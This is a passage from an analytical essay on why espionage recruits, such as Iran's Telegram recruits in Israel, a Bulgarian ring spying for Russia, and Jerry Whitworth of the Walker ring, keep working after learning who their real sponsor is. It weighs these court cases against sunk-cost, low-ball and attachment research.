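The most detailed account of a recruit who half-knew whom he was serving concerns a 23-year-old looking for temporary work. According to The Jerusalem Post, a Telegram contact called Joan had him photograph a traffic circle in Eilat. When Joan learned that he was doing renovation work at Ovda, an air base in southern Israel, Joan asked for a picture of the base, and he sent one of the room he was in. Joan then asked for photographs of the grounds, the position of an Iron Dome missile-defence system and the building where the soldiers slept. Prosecutors say that he now suspected Joan was an Iranian agent and decided to stay in touch for the money. He refused to photograph the grounds, and he passed on his employer's details with a wrong telephone number. But he filmed the road from the base for about seven minutes and received about $150 for it.

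Joan next asked the man to photograph the entrances and exits of a house in Eilat. He was to park far away and wear a second set of clothes that he could throw away afterwards. When an advance of about $100 arrived, he looked up the sender, saw that the money came from Iran and turned the job down. His decision to check suggests that he was not wilfully blind. Yet he did one more job after learning this. A block on his PayPal account had cut him off from his earnings, and Joan offered to replace the balance if he sent another video. He filmed ten minutes of road the next day. Prosecutors say he avoided Joan's tasks after that. If their account is right, learning about Iran changed which jobs he would accept well before it stopped him working altogether.

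Ynet (2026) reported a case that ended more abruptly. A 21-year-old from Jerusalem answered an advertisement for highly paid work and reached a man called Michael, who told him that he liked religious Jews and asked him to film a park. Prosecutors say that he realised "at a certain stage" that Michael was working for Iran. He nevertheless continued through the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, and even suggested a site to film. According to Particle.news' *Jerusalem 21-Year-Old Indicted for Contact With Iranian Agent and Passing Information*, he later cut contact after Michael made an antisemitic remark. This claim is weakly supported, because Particle.news summarises other outlets' reporting and neither Ynet nor The Jerusalem Post (2026) mentions the remark. If it is true, perhaps the remark made Iran's hostility feel personal in a way that learning whom Michael worked for had not.

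Another man may have quit because he realised what he was involved in, but the claim comes from his lawyer. Ynet's *Spy suspect sought swingers, found Iranian agents instead* reports that prosecutors allege he and another man from the northern town of Nesher drove at night to place a camera near the defence minister's home. They turned back when they saw what they took for a security patrol. The lawyer argued that his client withdrew once he realised the nature of the activities, and also that he was "unaware and deceived throughout". Both statements can be true if he saw that the job was shady without learning that Iran was behind it. In that case he objected to the job rather than the sponsor, though the patrol also gave him a good reason to turn back.

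The women whom Israel charged in January 2022 were recruited online in an earlier, slower way. DW reported that a man posing as an Iranian Jew approached them on Facebook and kept up some of the contacts for years on WhatsApp. Israeli media described the women as Jewish immigrants from Iran. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, said they took payment for intelligence work although they suspected him. DW attributes the suspicion to some of the women, and *Four Israeli Women Arrested For Providing Intelligence To Iran* to the women in general. Both versions report a Shin Bet allegation, which doesn't date the suspicion. Years of contact after a suspicion in the first month would be much stronger evidence than years of trust with some doubts at the end.

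Some recruits were told from the start whom they would be serving. Ynet's *Israeli indicted for working for Iran in exchange for crypto payments* reports that an automated Telegram account thanked a man from Ashkelon for contacting "the Iranian Intelligence Service", and that he continued the contact. The main suspect from Nesher allegedly got a first message from someone who claimed to be "from the Iranian agency".

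| Recruit | First cover story | When and how the recruit understood | What the recruit did next | Pay | Status and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovation worker, 23 | Temporary work on Telegram | Suspected Iran when Joan asked about Iron Dome; later traced a payment to Iran | Refused risky jobs, filmed roads, then avoided further tasks | About $80 at the start and $150 for one video, plus a replaced balance | Allegation; The Jerusalem Post |
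| Jerusalem man, 21 | Highly paid job on Telegram | "At a certain stage"; no cause reported | Continued during a war; reportedly broke off after an antisemitic remark | About $5,100 according to Ynet, about $3,000 according to Particle.news | Allegation; Ynet. Break reported only by Particle.news |
| Second man from Nesher, 25 | Job from another man in his town | Disputed | Withdrew, according to his lawyer | None reported | Defence claim; Ynet |
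| Women charged in 2022 | Facebook contact posing as an Iranian Jew | Suspected an Iranian agent; date unknown | Continued, some for years | $5,000 in one case | Allegation; DW |
| Stern | Paid tasks from "Anna Elena" on Telegram | Suspicion grew as the tasks took on a security character | Continued without inquiring; refused a few tasks | Cryptocurrency; total not reported | Verdict that he suspected; The Jerusalem Post |
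| Ashkelon man, 36 | None | From the start | Sent false locations, refused to smuggle packages | $4,225 | Allegation; Ynet |

Unsurprisingly, the indictments often describe someone who understood and carried on. Israeli law requires criminal intent for most offences, so prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant knew or suspected. They have little reason to charge someone who never suspected anything, and they may never hear of someone who suspected and stopped.

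According to New Lines Magazine's summary, Haaretz reached a very different conclusion from the prosecutors. It found that most of the detainees were "clueless" and, even after several missions, did not understand that they might be helping people who threatened Israel's security. The two accounts can't both be right about most of the same people. Stern's conviction supports the prosecutors, but it shows only that one man had suspicions. Fabian noted in October that most of the cases were still in the courts.

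### Whether money kept them working

Israeli security officials call the recruitment campaign "Operation Money", and the court found that Stern acted for money rather than out of sympathy for Iran. But a person can start a job for the pay and stay for another reason, such as fear or excitement. Whether pay kept recruits working after they guessed whom they served is therefore a separate question.

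If it was, recruits should treat each task as a separate bargain. Suppose a recruit can earn $150 by filming a road he is driving along anyway. He thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the video will get him caught, and he would pay $100,000 to stay out of prison. The expected cost is $100, so he comes out $50 ahead. If photographing a missile battery carries one chance in 20 of arrest, its expected cost is $5,000, and he should refuse any smaller fee. When he learns that the customer is Iran, he has to count his reluctance to help an enemy, and perhaps a longer sentence, as further costs. He will still film the road if these add less than $50, or if he persuades himself that a video of a public road can't hurt anyone.

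The numbers are invented, but the alleged behaviour fits the pattern well. The renovation worker filmed roads but refused to film the air base. The Times of Israel's *Israeli man indicted for carrying out activities on behalf of Iranian agents* (2025) describes a man from Petah Tikva who sprayed pro-Iranian graffiti, reportedly for $7,000, but never acted on requests to photograph army bases and the home of the Shin Bet's chief. IBTimes UK describes an army reservist who filmed bases but did not attempt to kill his own commander, for which his handler had allegedly offered him $33,000.

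Money could still explain the recruits' behaviour even though the sums were small. Very few people would knowingly accept years in prison for a few hundred dollars, but the fees were generous for the effort, and somebody who badly needs $150 and thinks he won't get caught doesn't need a large payment. According to New Lines Magazine, nearly all the suspects came from poor or marginalised backgrounds.

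The refusals are harder to interpret, because both fear and conscience can produce them. Anna told Stern that her missions paid from $100 to $100,000. JNS's *Three Israelis arrested for harming national security at Iran’s behest* reports that, according to the authorities, Stern agreed to everything except murder and setting fire to a forest. JNS's *Haredi student convicted of conspiring with Iran* gives two motives for his refusals, fear of arrest and fear of harming Israel. But the court found that he had been willing to do some of the other serious tasks and gave up only because he couldn't manage them. A list of tasks that a recruit didn't carry out can therefore mix refusals with failures. Still, if conscience explains even some of the refusals, these recruits had some loyalty to their country, and the handlers could buy only work that seemed harmless enough.

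Among the Israeli cases, that of the main suspect from Nesher is the best evidence that money motivates recruits. He complained about his pay, which was 120 shekels ($34) for photographing a street sign and 400 shekels for a parking lot, but he kept accepting work. When he refused to move a camera, his handler threatened to hand him over to the Israeli authorities, and he complied. After contact with that handler ended, prosecutors say, he went looking for another handler, knowing that he would be working for Iran. The first handler's threats can't explain that, and neither can attachment to a man he had not yet met, though excitement might. The new handler had him deliver a bag that supposedly contained soap. He suspected that it held explosives but allegedly chose not to find out, and delivered it for 4,000 shekels.

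Money also gives a recruit a reason to cheat. The Ashkelon man sent false coordinates and passed off footage of a building site as Egypt. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that a 19-year-old from central Israel took more than 60,000 shekels through a digital wallet and supplied plans to attack Iran that a friend had forged with AI. Handlers who work entirely through a phone can't easily check what they get. *Israeli Man Indicted For Aiding Iranian Agent During Wartime* (The Free Press Journal, 2025) describes a man who filmed the wrong place in Petah Tikva and was still paid. A recruit who stays only for the pay has reason to supply the least that the handler will accept, so a recruit who stays in contact may not be useful to the sponsor.

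Claiming to have cheated the handler is also a convenient defence. The 19-year-old admitted knowing he was dealing with an Iranian but said he was only trying to "scam" him. The forgery supports his claim, but he also sent genuine copies of his passport and driving licence. The Times of Israel's *Two young men charged with spying for Iran* (2026) reports that he stayed in touch after the agent threatened his family, and that he had bought a ticket to Dubai to meet him. He may have been a swindler who was gradually becoming a recruit. Prosecutors also pointed out that false warnings of an Israeli attack could have provoked a real attack by Iran.

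Other cases fit the money explanation less well. Ynet's *Israelis face espionage charges of spying for Iran, in court indictment* concerns two young men from Tiberias whose handlers at first posed as left-wing protesters against the government. The pair allegedly agreed to travel to Iran for training in assassination. That is far more serious than filming a road, and a political grievance or a taste for adventure could explain it as well as money could. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli charged with filming route to IDF base for Iran*, prosecutors say that a man approached Iranian agents himself, for money and out of revenge over Gaza. UA.News' *Man in Israel charged with passing data to Iranian agents* adds that the indictment doesn't mention any payment for his work. He knew whom he was serving from the start, but his case still suggests that not everyone who works for Iran does it for the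 fee.

### Claimed ignorance at a London trial

Most of the Israeli defendants have not yet had their accounts tested at a full trial. A London jury heard three months of evidence about a similar claim in the case of six Bulgarians who spied for Russia between 2020 and 2023, following journalists and other targets around Europe. They were not strangers recruited online. Orlin Roussev ran the group from a former guest house in Norfolk and usually passed tasks to the others through Biser Dzhambazov, who had relationships with two of the women. Roussev took instructions from Jan Marsalek, a fugitive Austrian businessman whom prosecutors described as an intermediary for Russian intelligence.

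Roussev, Dzhambazov and Ivan Stoyanov pleaded guilty. According to the BBC's *Bulgarians guilty of spying for Russia in the UK*, Katrin Ivanova and Vanya Gaberova admitted at trial to carrying out surveillance but denied knowing that it was for Russia. Tihomir Ivanchev did not testify but had told the police much the same. The jury unanimously convicted Ivanova, Gaberova and Ivanchev in March 2025.

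The sentencing remarks in *R v Roussev and others* (Hilliard, 2025) suggest that the two women gave different innocent explanations. Ivanova said she thought the work was about exposing corruption. Gaberova's explanation seems to have involved Interpol, the international police organisation. The judge was sure she knew that talk of Interpol was only a cover that Dzhambazov had ready to use if necessary. The police had found false Interpol documents in Dzhambazov's name, so the cover story did exist. The dispute was over whether he used it to deceive Gaberova or kept it for strangers who became suspicious.

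Evidence from when they did the work counted against both women. Gaberova had photographed a wanted poster of Marsalek at Munich airport and had sent a friend messages about putting up pro-Russian stickers and graffiti in Vienna. Dzhambazov had forwarded messages to Ivanova about Russians taking over an operation in Montenegro, where she then met members of the Russian team. The judge was also sure Ivanova knew Dzhambazov was trying to buy military equipment for Russia.

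Roussev went further than claiming ignorance and maintained, as late as October 2024, that he had worked for an Israeli client with links to Mossad, and through that client for Serbian and Kazakh intelligence. By pleading guilty, he admitted that this was untrue. He had invented a false flag after his arrest, which is a good reason to be careful with any recruit who first mentions a more respectable sponsor once in custody.

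The verdicts establish what the defendants knew more clearly than how they responded to learning it. The judge was satisfied that Ivanchev had understood from the start what he was getting involved in, so Ivanchev had no later discovery to respond to. The judge accepted that Dzhambazov might have involved Ivanova at the very beginning against her better judgement, but gave no date for when she learned about Russia. She was an enthusiastic participant "for a long time", and certainly knew at some point during it.

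Stoyanov is the closest of the six to Stern. The prosecution accepted that he was reckless about whether his information might be useful to Russia, meaning he took that risk without necessarily knowing that it would be. Recklessness is broader than wilful blindness, because a reckless person may have had no easy way to check. Stoyanov received just over €12,000, Ivanchev at least €15,949, Gaberova at least €28,405 and Ivanova at least €149,978, and some of this covered expenses. The judge concluded that money motivated all the defendants. But those who received more also did more work, so the payments can't show whether higher fees made anyone more willing to serve Russia.

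Ivanchev had stopped taking part before the police arrested the others in February 2023, but the judge did not say why he stopped. The police arrested him a year later, and he told them he had talked to MI5, Britain's domestic security service, several times. He still received eight years, the same term the judge set for Gaberova before deducting her time in immigration detention.

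## Sunk costs, compromise and the price of getting out

Tihomir Ivanchev dropped out of the Bulgarian ring before the police broke it up, but he still received eight years in prison. Stopping doesn't undo what a recruit has already done. By the time Marta learns where the docking schedules really go, she has been selling them for three years. Those years could keep her working in two ways.

She may be unable to bear wasting what she has already put in, which would be a sunk-cost error. Or she may reasonably be weighing the risk of leaving, since Paul could send the navy the papers with her fingerprints on them.

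People often merge sunk costs with the penalty for leaving by saying that a spy is "in too deep". If the police promised Marta an amnesty for everything, she would face almost no penalty for leaving, but the three years would still be wasted.

Compromise holds recruits by making the consequences of leaving worse. If Paul could never use the papers Marta stole, they would give him no hold over her, however much effort she had put into stealing them.

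### What it would cost Marta to leave

Years in prison are the easiest of Marta's possible losses to count. The figures here are invented. If she continues, there is a 30 per cent chance that the police will catch her and she will serve 30 years, which gives an expected 0.3 × 30 = 9 years in prison. She values Paul's money as much as two years of freedom, so continuing leaves her the equivalent of seven years of freedom worse off.

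If she quits silently, the police may still catch her for what she has already done. She puts the chance at 20 per cent and the sentence at 25 years, which gives an expected sentence of 5 years. A further 15 per cent chance that Paul's service will expose her for leaving adds 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 years, bringing the total to 8.75 years. If she confesses, she will serve ten years for certain.

Continuing therefore carries the smallest expected loss, and Marta can reach that conclusion without considering wasted effort. When she first met Paul, she could have refused him and lost nothing, so a bargain with an expected loss of seven years would have been terrible. It is her best option now because her past acts mean she can expect to lose even more by getting out.

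Fairly small changes would reverse her choice:

| Situation | Continue | Quit silently | Confess | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 7 | 8.75 | 10 | Continue |
| She decides that the sponsor's threat is a bluff | 7 | 5 | 10 | Quit |
| Paul stops paying | 9 | 8.75 | 10 | Quit, barely |
| Paul stops paying and she thinks the threat is a bluff | 9 | 5 | 10 | Quit |
| Prosecutors offer three years for a confession | 7 | 8.75 | 3 | Confess |

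Even a fairly weak threat can work. Without it, Marta loses 5 by quitting, so Paul's service only has to make her believe that the chance of exposure is above 8 per cent, since 0.08 × 25 = 2. Paul may never need to mention the threat. But a service that exposes a former recruit gives the police a witness and loses its only hold over her, so it would seldom gain by carrying out the threat. A recruit who realises this may well quit anyway.

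Discovering the real sponsor gives Marta a further reason to quit, which can be measured by the extra time she would serve in prison to avoid helping the rival state. Suppose she would serve one year. Continuing is now as bad for her as 8 years in prison, but quitting is still worse, so she continues. She would quit only if she were willing to serve more than 1.75 extra years. She could therefore detest the real sponsor and keep working for it, and she would look loyal to an outside observer.

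Real recruits can only guess at these probabilities. They may also care much less about a possible prison sentence in ten years than about one that would begin next week, which favours continuing over confessing. Each new delivery tends to lengthen the sentence they face, so they risk a longer one if they leave next year than if they leave today.

### An offer in a San Diego bar

Jerry Whitworth, the US Navy radioman in John Walker's spy ring, weighed very similar options in letters to the FBI while he was still free. Judge Boochever's opinion for the Ninth Circuit appeals court, *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Jerry Alfred Whitworth, Defendant-appellant* (1988), gives a detailed account.

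Whitworth met Walker in 1970 at a navy radio school where Walker was the chief instructor, and they soon became best friends. Walker had been selling navy codes to the Soviet Union since 1968. In September 1974 he took Whitworth to a bar in San Diego and asked for a "blood oath" of silence, much as the CIA had students sign a secrecy oath before it told them anything. Then he told Whitworth that he sold classified material and offered him a share of the business.

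Whitworth wanted to know who the buyers were. Walker said he wasn't sure, but mentioned allied countries such as Israel, private organisations such as the naval reference work *Jane's Fighting Ships*, and possibly the Mafia. This was a much vaguer false flag than the ones the KGB recommended in its survey, and Whitworth could believe in whichever buyer he found easiest to accept.

Whitworth could not have thought the work was innocent, though. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Had ‘Larceny in His Heart,’ Walker Says*, the two men discussed how serious espionage was and believed they could be executed for it, although the death penalty did not then apply to peacetime spying. Walker testified that Whitworth's only qualm was whether Walker's wife, Barbara, knew. Whitworth had left the navy that June and rejoined to steal from it.

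This account of the meeting comes from Walker, who testified under a plea deal that also protected his son from a life sentence. Whitworth did not testify at the trial.

Over the next nine years, Whitworth photographed secret messages and the cards and tapes that changed the settings of the navy's code machines each day. He worked on two aircraft carriers, a supply ship and two shore bases, and Walker passed his film to the Soviets. The Los Angeles Times' *Walker Says Soviets Equipped Whitworth With a $10,000 Van* reports that the Soviets doubled his pay to $4,000 a month within three years of his first delivery. They also paid for a van, which he parked at a naval air station in California. He told his co-workers he napped in it at lunchtime, but he used it to photograph codes. By Boochever's figures, he received $122,000 by the end of 1979 and $210,000 over the next three years, a total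 of $332,000.

### When Whitworth knew

In his first letter to the FBI, in May 1984, Whitworth wrote that he hadn't known the material was going to the Soviet Union until he had been involved for "a few years", and that he had felt remorse ever since. His first deliveries covered 1975 and early 1976, so he would have learned the truth in about 1978 or 1979. If that is right, he carried on for roughly another five years and received most of his money in that time.

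Prosecutors argued that Whitworth must have known he was aiding the Soviets. Witnesses said the navy constantly drilled its radiomen on keeping codes out of Soviet hands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Knew He Was Aiding Soviets, Prosecutor Insists*. Walker testified that a friendly government or a criminal gang would have had no sensible use for such codes. The appeals court later ruled that the jury should not have heard this testimony, because Walker was guessing at what Whitworth thought, but it considered the error harmless.

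Whitworth's own behaviour was more revealing than Walker's opinion of it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Seeks to Prove Whitworth Knew Soviets Got Data* (1986) reports that he asked Walker to find out from the buyers how Christopher Boyce, who had sold American secrets to the Soviet Union, was caught. The request would have made little sense if he thought the buyers were Israeli. The FBI arrested Boyce in January 1977, so Whitworth can't have asked before then. Marcus (1986), in *Espionage Trial Focuses On Whitworth's Intent*, adds that Whitworth never pointed out material about Israel or the Middle East to Walker, but did draw his attention to a 1983 message about American fighters entering Soviet airspace.

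Walker also said that the two of them had agreed to claim, if arrested, that they were selling to a friendly nation or an ally. They would hardly have needed to agree on this cover story if they had believed it. But Boochever gives no date for the agreement, and the evidence for it is Walker's word.

The defence said Whitworth had believed the buyer was Israel. The Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Jury Told He Thought Israel Got Data* reports that his lawyer, James Larson, described Israel as a close ally with a strong intelligence service and a "prime candidate" for the codes. The prosecutor objected that nobody had produced evidence that Israel received them. This was true, but it didn't answer Larson's argument, which was about what Whitworth believed.

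Larson also argued that Whitworth left the ring when he learned that the Soviets were the buyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spying Was Just Like a Business, Walker Says* (1986). This is very hard to reconcile with the letter, because if Whitworth had quit on learning the truth, he could not have felt remorse about it for years while still making deliveries.

Walker said he never told Whitworth who the buyers were, though Whitworth asked many times. Whitworth probably had suspicions early on and became surer over several years. He kept asking, so he wasn't wilfully blind in the strict sense, but he went on working when the answers were vague. If he was already nearly sure in 1975, he had no real discovery to respond to, and the case shows only that he would take Soviet money. But if his letter was truthful, he is one of the clearer examples of someone who learned the sponsor was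 an enemy and carried on.

### From blurred film to a letter

By the early 1980s the partnership was under strain. Walker had minor suspicions about poor material Whitworth delivered in late 1981 and again in 1983, and wondered whether his friend was misleading him. Whitworth also kept changing his career plans. Marcus reports that Walker warned him this "could be dangerous to one's health". Walker later told the court that it could have interrupted the money and even got them both assassinated.

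In June 1983 Whitworth delivered film of messages from his last ship, the carrier *Enterprise*, but it was too out of focus for the Soviets to use. He had asked several times for more money for this material. Walker told the jury that the Soviets suspected a trick or blackmail, and Walker himself had worried that Whitworth was saving up messages to bargain with. The poor focus could also have come from carelessness brought on by guilt, or from the ship's rolling. Whitworth retired from the navy that October.

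Whitworth had kept copies of the *Enterprise* messages, and in April 1984 he handed over new photographs to replace the ones that had failed. He was owed money for that year of stealing, and a little more photography might have got him paid, so he had a good reason to finish the job, though it might look like a sunk-cost error. The Soviets then told Walker not to pay him. Whitworth was shocked, and three weeks later he wrote to the FBI.

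He typed the letter, signed it "RUS" and asked for complete immunity and no publicity in return for helping break up the ring. He said he had decided to stop supplying material and hadn't yet told his contact. He wrote that he had at first been told, under threat, that he couldn't leave without approval, but he now believed the threats were "a bluff". He asked the FBI to answer through the classified advertisements in the Monday edition of the *Los Angeles Times*.

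The FBI advertised on 21 May that it was considering his offer and asked him to call or write. RUS replied the same day that he couldn't trust a telephone call. He wished that people in his position had "a means of confidential consultation" with somebody in authority, without the risk of arrest. Others have since proposed a safe way out of this kind. He said that if he got no deal, he would tell his contact he was finished and get on with his life. The FBI twice offered to meet him in June, but he declined in a third letter.

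Its last offer appeared on 13 August. The text, printed in *Spy Ring* (Blum, 1986), proposed a meeting in Ensenada, Mexico, as "a neutral site" and offered to pay for the journey. RUS replied that he would think about Ensenada but had more or less decided to give up the idea of helping. He now thought it naive to expect that he could help without the public learning of his own part, and he believed the chance of anyone ever finding out was extremely remote as long as he kept quiet. The next day he wrote to Walker and resigned.

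The FBI had made it easier for Whitworth, who wrote as RUS, to talk, but it had not reduced the consequences of confessing. According to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022), the bureau and the Justice Department declined to grant immunity by mail. They didn't know who RUS was, what he had sold or whether he was telling the truth. But Whitworth would not identify himself until he had immunity, so neither side could safely go first.

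Whitworth's choices closely match the table. He got no money at his meetings with Walker from June 1983 onwards, and in April 1984 he learned that the Soviets did not intend to pay him for the *Enterprise* messages. By the time he wrote to the FBI, he no longer believed the threats either, so he had little reason to continue. Immunity would have given him a reason to confess, but he couldn't get it. That left quitting silently, which seemed to have almost no downside because he thought nobody would ever catch him. He had also retired and lost his access to secrets, so he gave up little by quitting, although Walker had told the Soviets in February that Whitworth was looking for a civilian job that would restore his access.

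His remorse may well have been real too. But by his own account he had felt it for years, so it can't explain why he wrote in May 1984 rather than in 1980. The refusal to pay, the retirement and the bluff explain the timing better. He was also asking prosecutors for mercy, which gave him a reason to exaggerate his remorse and to claim he had learned the truth late. The Christian Science Monitor's *Credibility of confessed spy key to Whitworth espionage trial* reports the prosecutors' view that he wanted to back out of his commitments to Walker and gain immunity in the process. The trial judge, John Vukasin, called the letters an "opening bid in a game", and the appeals court agreed.

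Nobody punished Whitworth for resigning, so as far as the evidence goes, the threats that had supposedly kept him in the ring were empty. When the Soviets heard the news in January 1985, they assured Walker that they would pay for the *Enterprise* messages after all. Walker told the court that Whitworth had suggested he find somebody with "lower labor costs". Walker also testified that he then tried to cut off contact with Whitworth as much as possible, since they no longer had any business to discuss.

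But he was badly wrong about the chance of discovery. Barbara Walker, his one worry in 1974, called the FBI three months after his last letter. Agents arrested her former husband, John Walker, in May 1985 and questioned Whitworth the same day. Blum writes that when they knocked, Whitworth was at his computer, writing John Walker a friendly letter about buying a house.

### What the trial decided

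At the end of the trial, Larson conceded that Whitworth had written the RUS letters. He explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Admitted Spying in Letters to FBI, His Lawyer Says* that he hoped the jury would convict his client only of disclosing codes, which carried a maximum of ten years. Each of the main espionage counts carried a life sentence.

The Israeli story helped Whitworth only because the indictment named the Soviet Union. The espionage law covers secrets passed to the advantage of any foreign nation, friendly or not. But Vukasin ruled that, because of the indictment's wording, the jury could convict Whitworth on those charges only if it found that he knew where the secrets went. Prosecutors challenged the ruling in the appeals court and lost.

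The jury still convicted him. In July 1986, after ten days of deliberation, it found him guilty on twelve of the thirteen counts, including all the counts of delivering secrets to the Soviet Union. The verdict means that he knew about the Soviets for at least some of the time, but it doesn't show when he learned.

Vukasin sentenced Whitworth to 365 years, with no parole for the first 60. According to *Whitworth Receives 365 Years for Spying*, Vukasin said that Whitworth "believes in nothing" and spent his life working out which way the wind was blowing so that he could profit from it. Walker, who had run the ring for 17 years, received life with the possibility of parole after ten because he had pleaded guilty and agreed to testify. Cooperating could evidently reduce a sentence greatly, even after an arrest. Whitworth had tried to trade his cooperation for complete immunity in 1984, when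 he had much more to offer, but gave up when he couldn't get everything he wanted.

### Sunk costs in the laboratory

The consequences of leaving explain Whitworth's behaviour well enough without any sunk-cost error. Experiments on sunk costs test whether people make the error at all when they face no threat for leaving.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play a company's finance chief. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, and the other half read that someone else had chosen. They then saw figures showing that the chosen division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other groups, including students who saw the same bad results but hadn't made the choice, gave the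 chosen division about $9 million.

Staw argued that people put in more to justify a decision they feel responsible for. Marta's discovery is bad news about her own decision, so she might respond by working harder for Paul. But Staw's students could hope that more money would rescue the failing division, whereas more docking schedules won't turn a rival into an ally. Marta can justify her decision only by changing her mind about the rival. The students also had nothing of their own at stake.

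In one experiment in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer randomly charged sixty people the full $15, $13 or $8 for season tickets at a university theatre. The tickets were identical, so the price should have made no difference to how often people went. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price went to 4.1 on average, and those with either discount went to about 3.3. In the second half of the season the difference was no longer statistically reliable.

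Their best-known result comes from an imaginary case in which an aircraft company is developing a plane that radar can't detect, and a competitor brings out a better one. When the project was 90 per cent complete, 41 of 48 people (85 per cent) would spend the last of the research budget to finish it. When the company had not yet started and would have to spend the same sum, only 10 of 60 (17 per cent) would do so. Part of the gap may reflect an exit cost rather than a sunk-cost error, because a manager who abandons a nearly finished project has to explain himself to his superiors.

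Later work mostly supports a real but modest sunk-cost effect. The meta-analysis *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) found that sunk costs and personal responsibility tend to make people persist with a failing course of action. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) tested a sunk-cost question on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. People were somewhat more willing to sit through a football match in freezing weather if they imagined they had paid for the ticket than if they imagined it had been free, a small difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Friedman and colleagues, 2007), people played a computer game in which they dug for treasure on islands and paid to move between them. The fallacy predicts that players would stay too long on islands that had been expensive to reach, but the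 effect was surprisingly small and erratic.

An effect of this size could sway a recruit who was close to indifferent, but it is unlikely to outweigh a serious fear of prison, whichever way that fear pushes her. It is also almost impossible to detect in an ordinary espionage case, because every delivery adds to both the effort already spent and the likely prison sentence. A recruit whose past work was legal would be a better test, since she would have a lot invested and little to fear.

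### Agreeing before the real price is known

Low-balling differs from sunk cost because the person need not have spent anything yet. The requester gets someone to agree, and only then reveals everything the request involves. Car dealers do this when they quote a good price, then claim to have found a mistake once the customer has decided to buy.

In *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance* (1978), Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether people keep to an agreement after learning of a drawback. They telephoned psychology students and asked them to take part in an experiment that started at seven in the morning. Among students who heard the time immediately, 31 per cent agreed and 24 per cent of the whole group came. Other students heard the time only after they had said yes, and were then asked whether they would still come. In that group, 56 per cent agreed and 53 per cent of the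 whole group came.

In a further experiment, the technique worked better when people had freely chosen the first commitment. If that holds outside the laboratory, a sponsor that forces recruits into the work would gain less from low-balling than one that lets them volunteer. Burger and Caputo (2015) pooled the published studies in *The Low-Ball Compliance Procedure* and found the low-ball effect reliable.

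Recruiting under a false flag has the same structure as low-balling, but the students were only deciding whether to get up early. Nobody would punish them for coming or staying home, and the experiment was over within days. They learned that the task was more inconvenient than they had thought, whereas Marta learns that she is working for a different side and that Paul has lied to her from the beginning. The standard low-ball experiments don't test whether a customer who catches the dealer lying would walk out.

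The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over either. In Cialdini's telephone experiment, low-balling multiplied the odds of agreement by a little under three. If an honest offer from the rival state would have won over one clerk in 100 (again an invented number), the same multiplication would bring the figure to about three in 100. Nobody knows whether odds from a study of early-morning appointments apply to treason, but the calculation suggests that low-balling alone would leave most recruits wanting to get out once they knew the truth, so fear or money would have to hold them.

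Whitworth is a poor example of low-balling in one respect, because he heard most of the bad news before he agreed. He knew the work was illegal and thought he might die for it, and Walker concealed only the buyer's identity.

Jerry Burger and Richard Petty asked why the technique works in *The Low-Ball Compliance Technique* (1981). People might feel committed to the task they have agreed to do, or they might feel they owe something to the person who asked. In three experiments, Burger and Petty varied whether the more demanding request came from the original requester or from somebody else. People were more likely to comply when the same person asked again, which commitment to the task alone wouldn't explain. Burger and Petty concluded that people complied mainly because they felt an unfulfilled obligation to the requester.

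This finding is easier to apply to espionage than the percentages are. It predicts that Marta would find it harder to refuse Paul than to refuse a stranger his service sent in his place, even if both asked for the same schedules. It would also help explain why Whitworth kept delivering film after he understood who the buyers were, since Walker was still the one asking for it and the Soviets had never asked him for anything. But Walker also brought the money, so Whitworth may have continued for the pay.

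## Attachment to the person who recruited them

Attachment is loyalty to the handler that lasts after the recruit's belief about the sponsor changes. Marta is attached to Paul if she learns that her schedules go to the rival state, detests that state, and still copies the next batch because Paul is the one asking. Her loyalty might be love, friendship, or only a feeling of owing something to the person who first asked, which Burger and Petty found in their low-ball experiments. It is unclear whether Jerry Whitworth kept working out of loyalty to his friend John Walker or for the pay.

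If Marta keeps working because she is attached to Paul, she will probably continue for any sponsor as long as he stays. She will probably quit if his service replaces him with a stranger, even one who offers the same money and can blackmail her with the same stolen papers. A recruit who works for the pay would probably care little about a change of handler.

Real handlers seldom vanish for no reason, though. A service often withdraws a handler because the police are getting close, and that frightens the recruit too. If she then quits, it may be because she misses him or just because she is scared.

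### Courtship as a method

From the 1950s the HVA, the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, sent men who became known as Romeos to West Germany to court women who worked in government offices. Its chief, Markus Wolf, thought a well-placed secretary could supply more information than ten diplomats. According to the CIA's *Romeo Spies*, most of the women were naive at first but usually came to suspect that their lovers worked for the other side. Many ended the relationship when the men asked them to spy. Others agreed, and some of those relationships lasted for decades.

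The record contains almost nothing about the women who ended the relationship, and fewer women stayed than is commonly believed. *Women Agents in the East German State Security* (Müller-Enbergs and Friis, 2021) cites a study of 499 agents whom the German authorities investigated after reunification. Only seven fitted the Romeo pattern, and the HVA had filed even those as ideological recruitments or false flags.

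A 1987 HVA training manual contains a version of the attachment hypothesis, claiming that female agents commit first to a person they love or like, and only then to the cause he represents. The men who ran the HVA's agents had little basis for thinking this was specific to women. In the 1960s, Stasi major Manfred Hempel had studied why East Germans cooperated with the ministry and found that their motives differed very little between men and women.

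The manual also warned that the emotional bond could not hold a recruit on its own in the long run. Officers were to "stabilise" it with other motives, such as sympathy for East Germany. One recruit, an interpreter at NATO's command centre in Paris and a devout Catholic, believed that her lover was a Danish military intelligence officer. She began to feel guilty about the affair and the spying, and wanted to confess. The HVA evidently doubted that she would go on spying for her lover's sake alone, and sent her an agent posing as a Danish-speaking priest, who absolved her and encouraged her to carry on.

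### Told while they could still refuse

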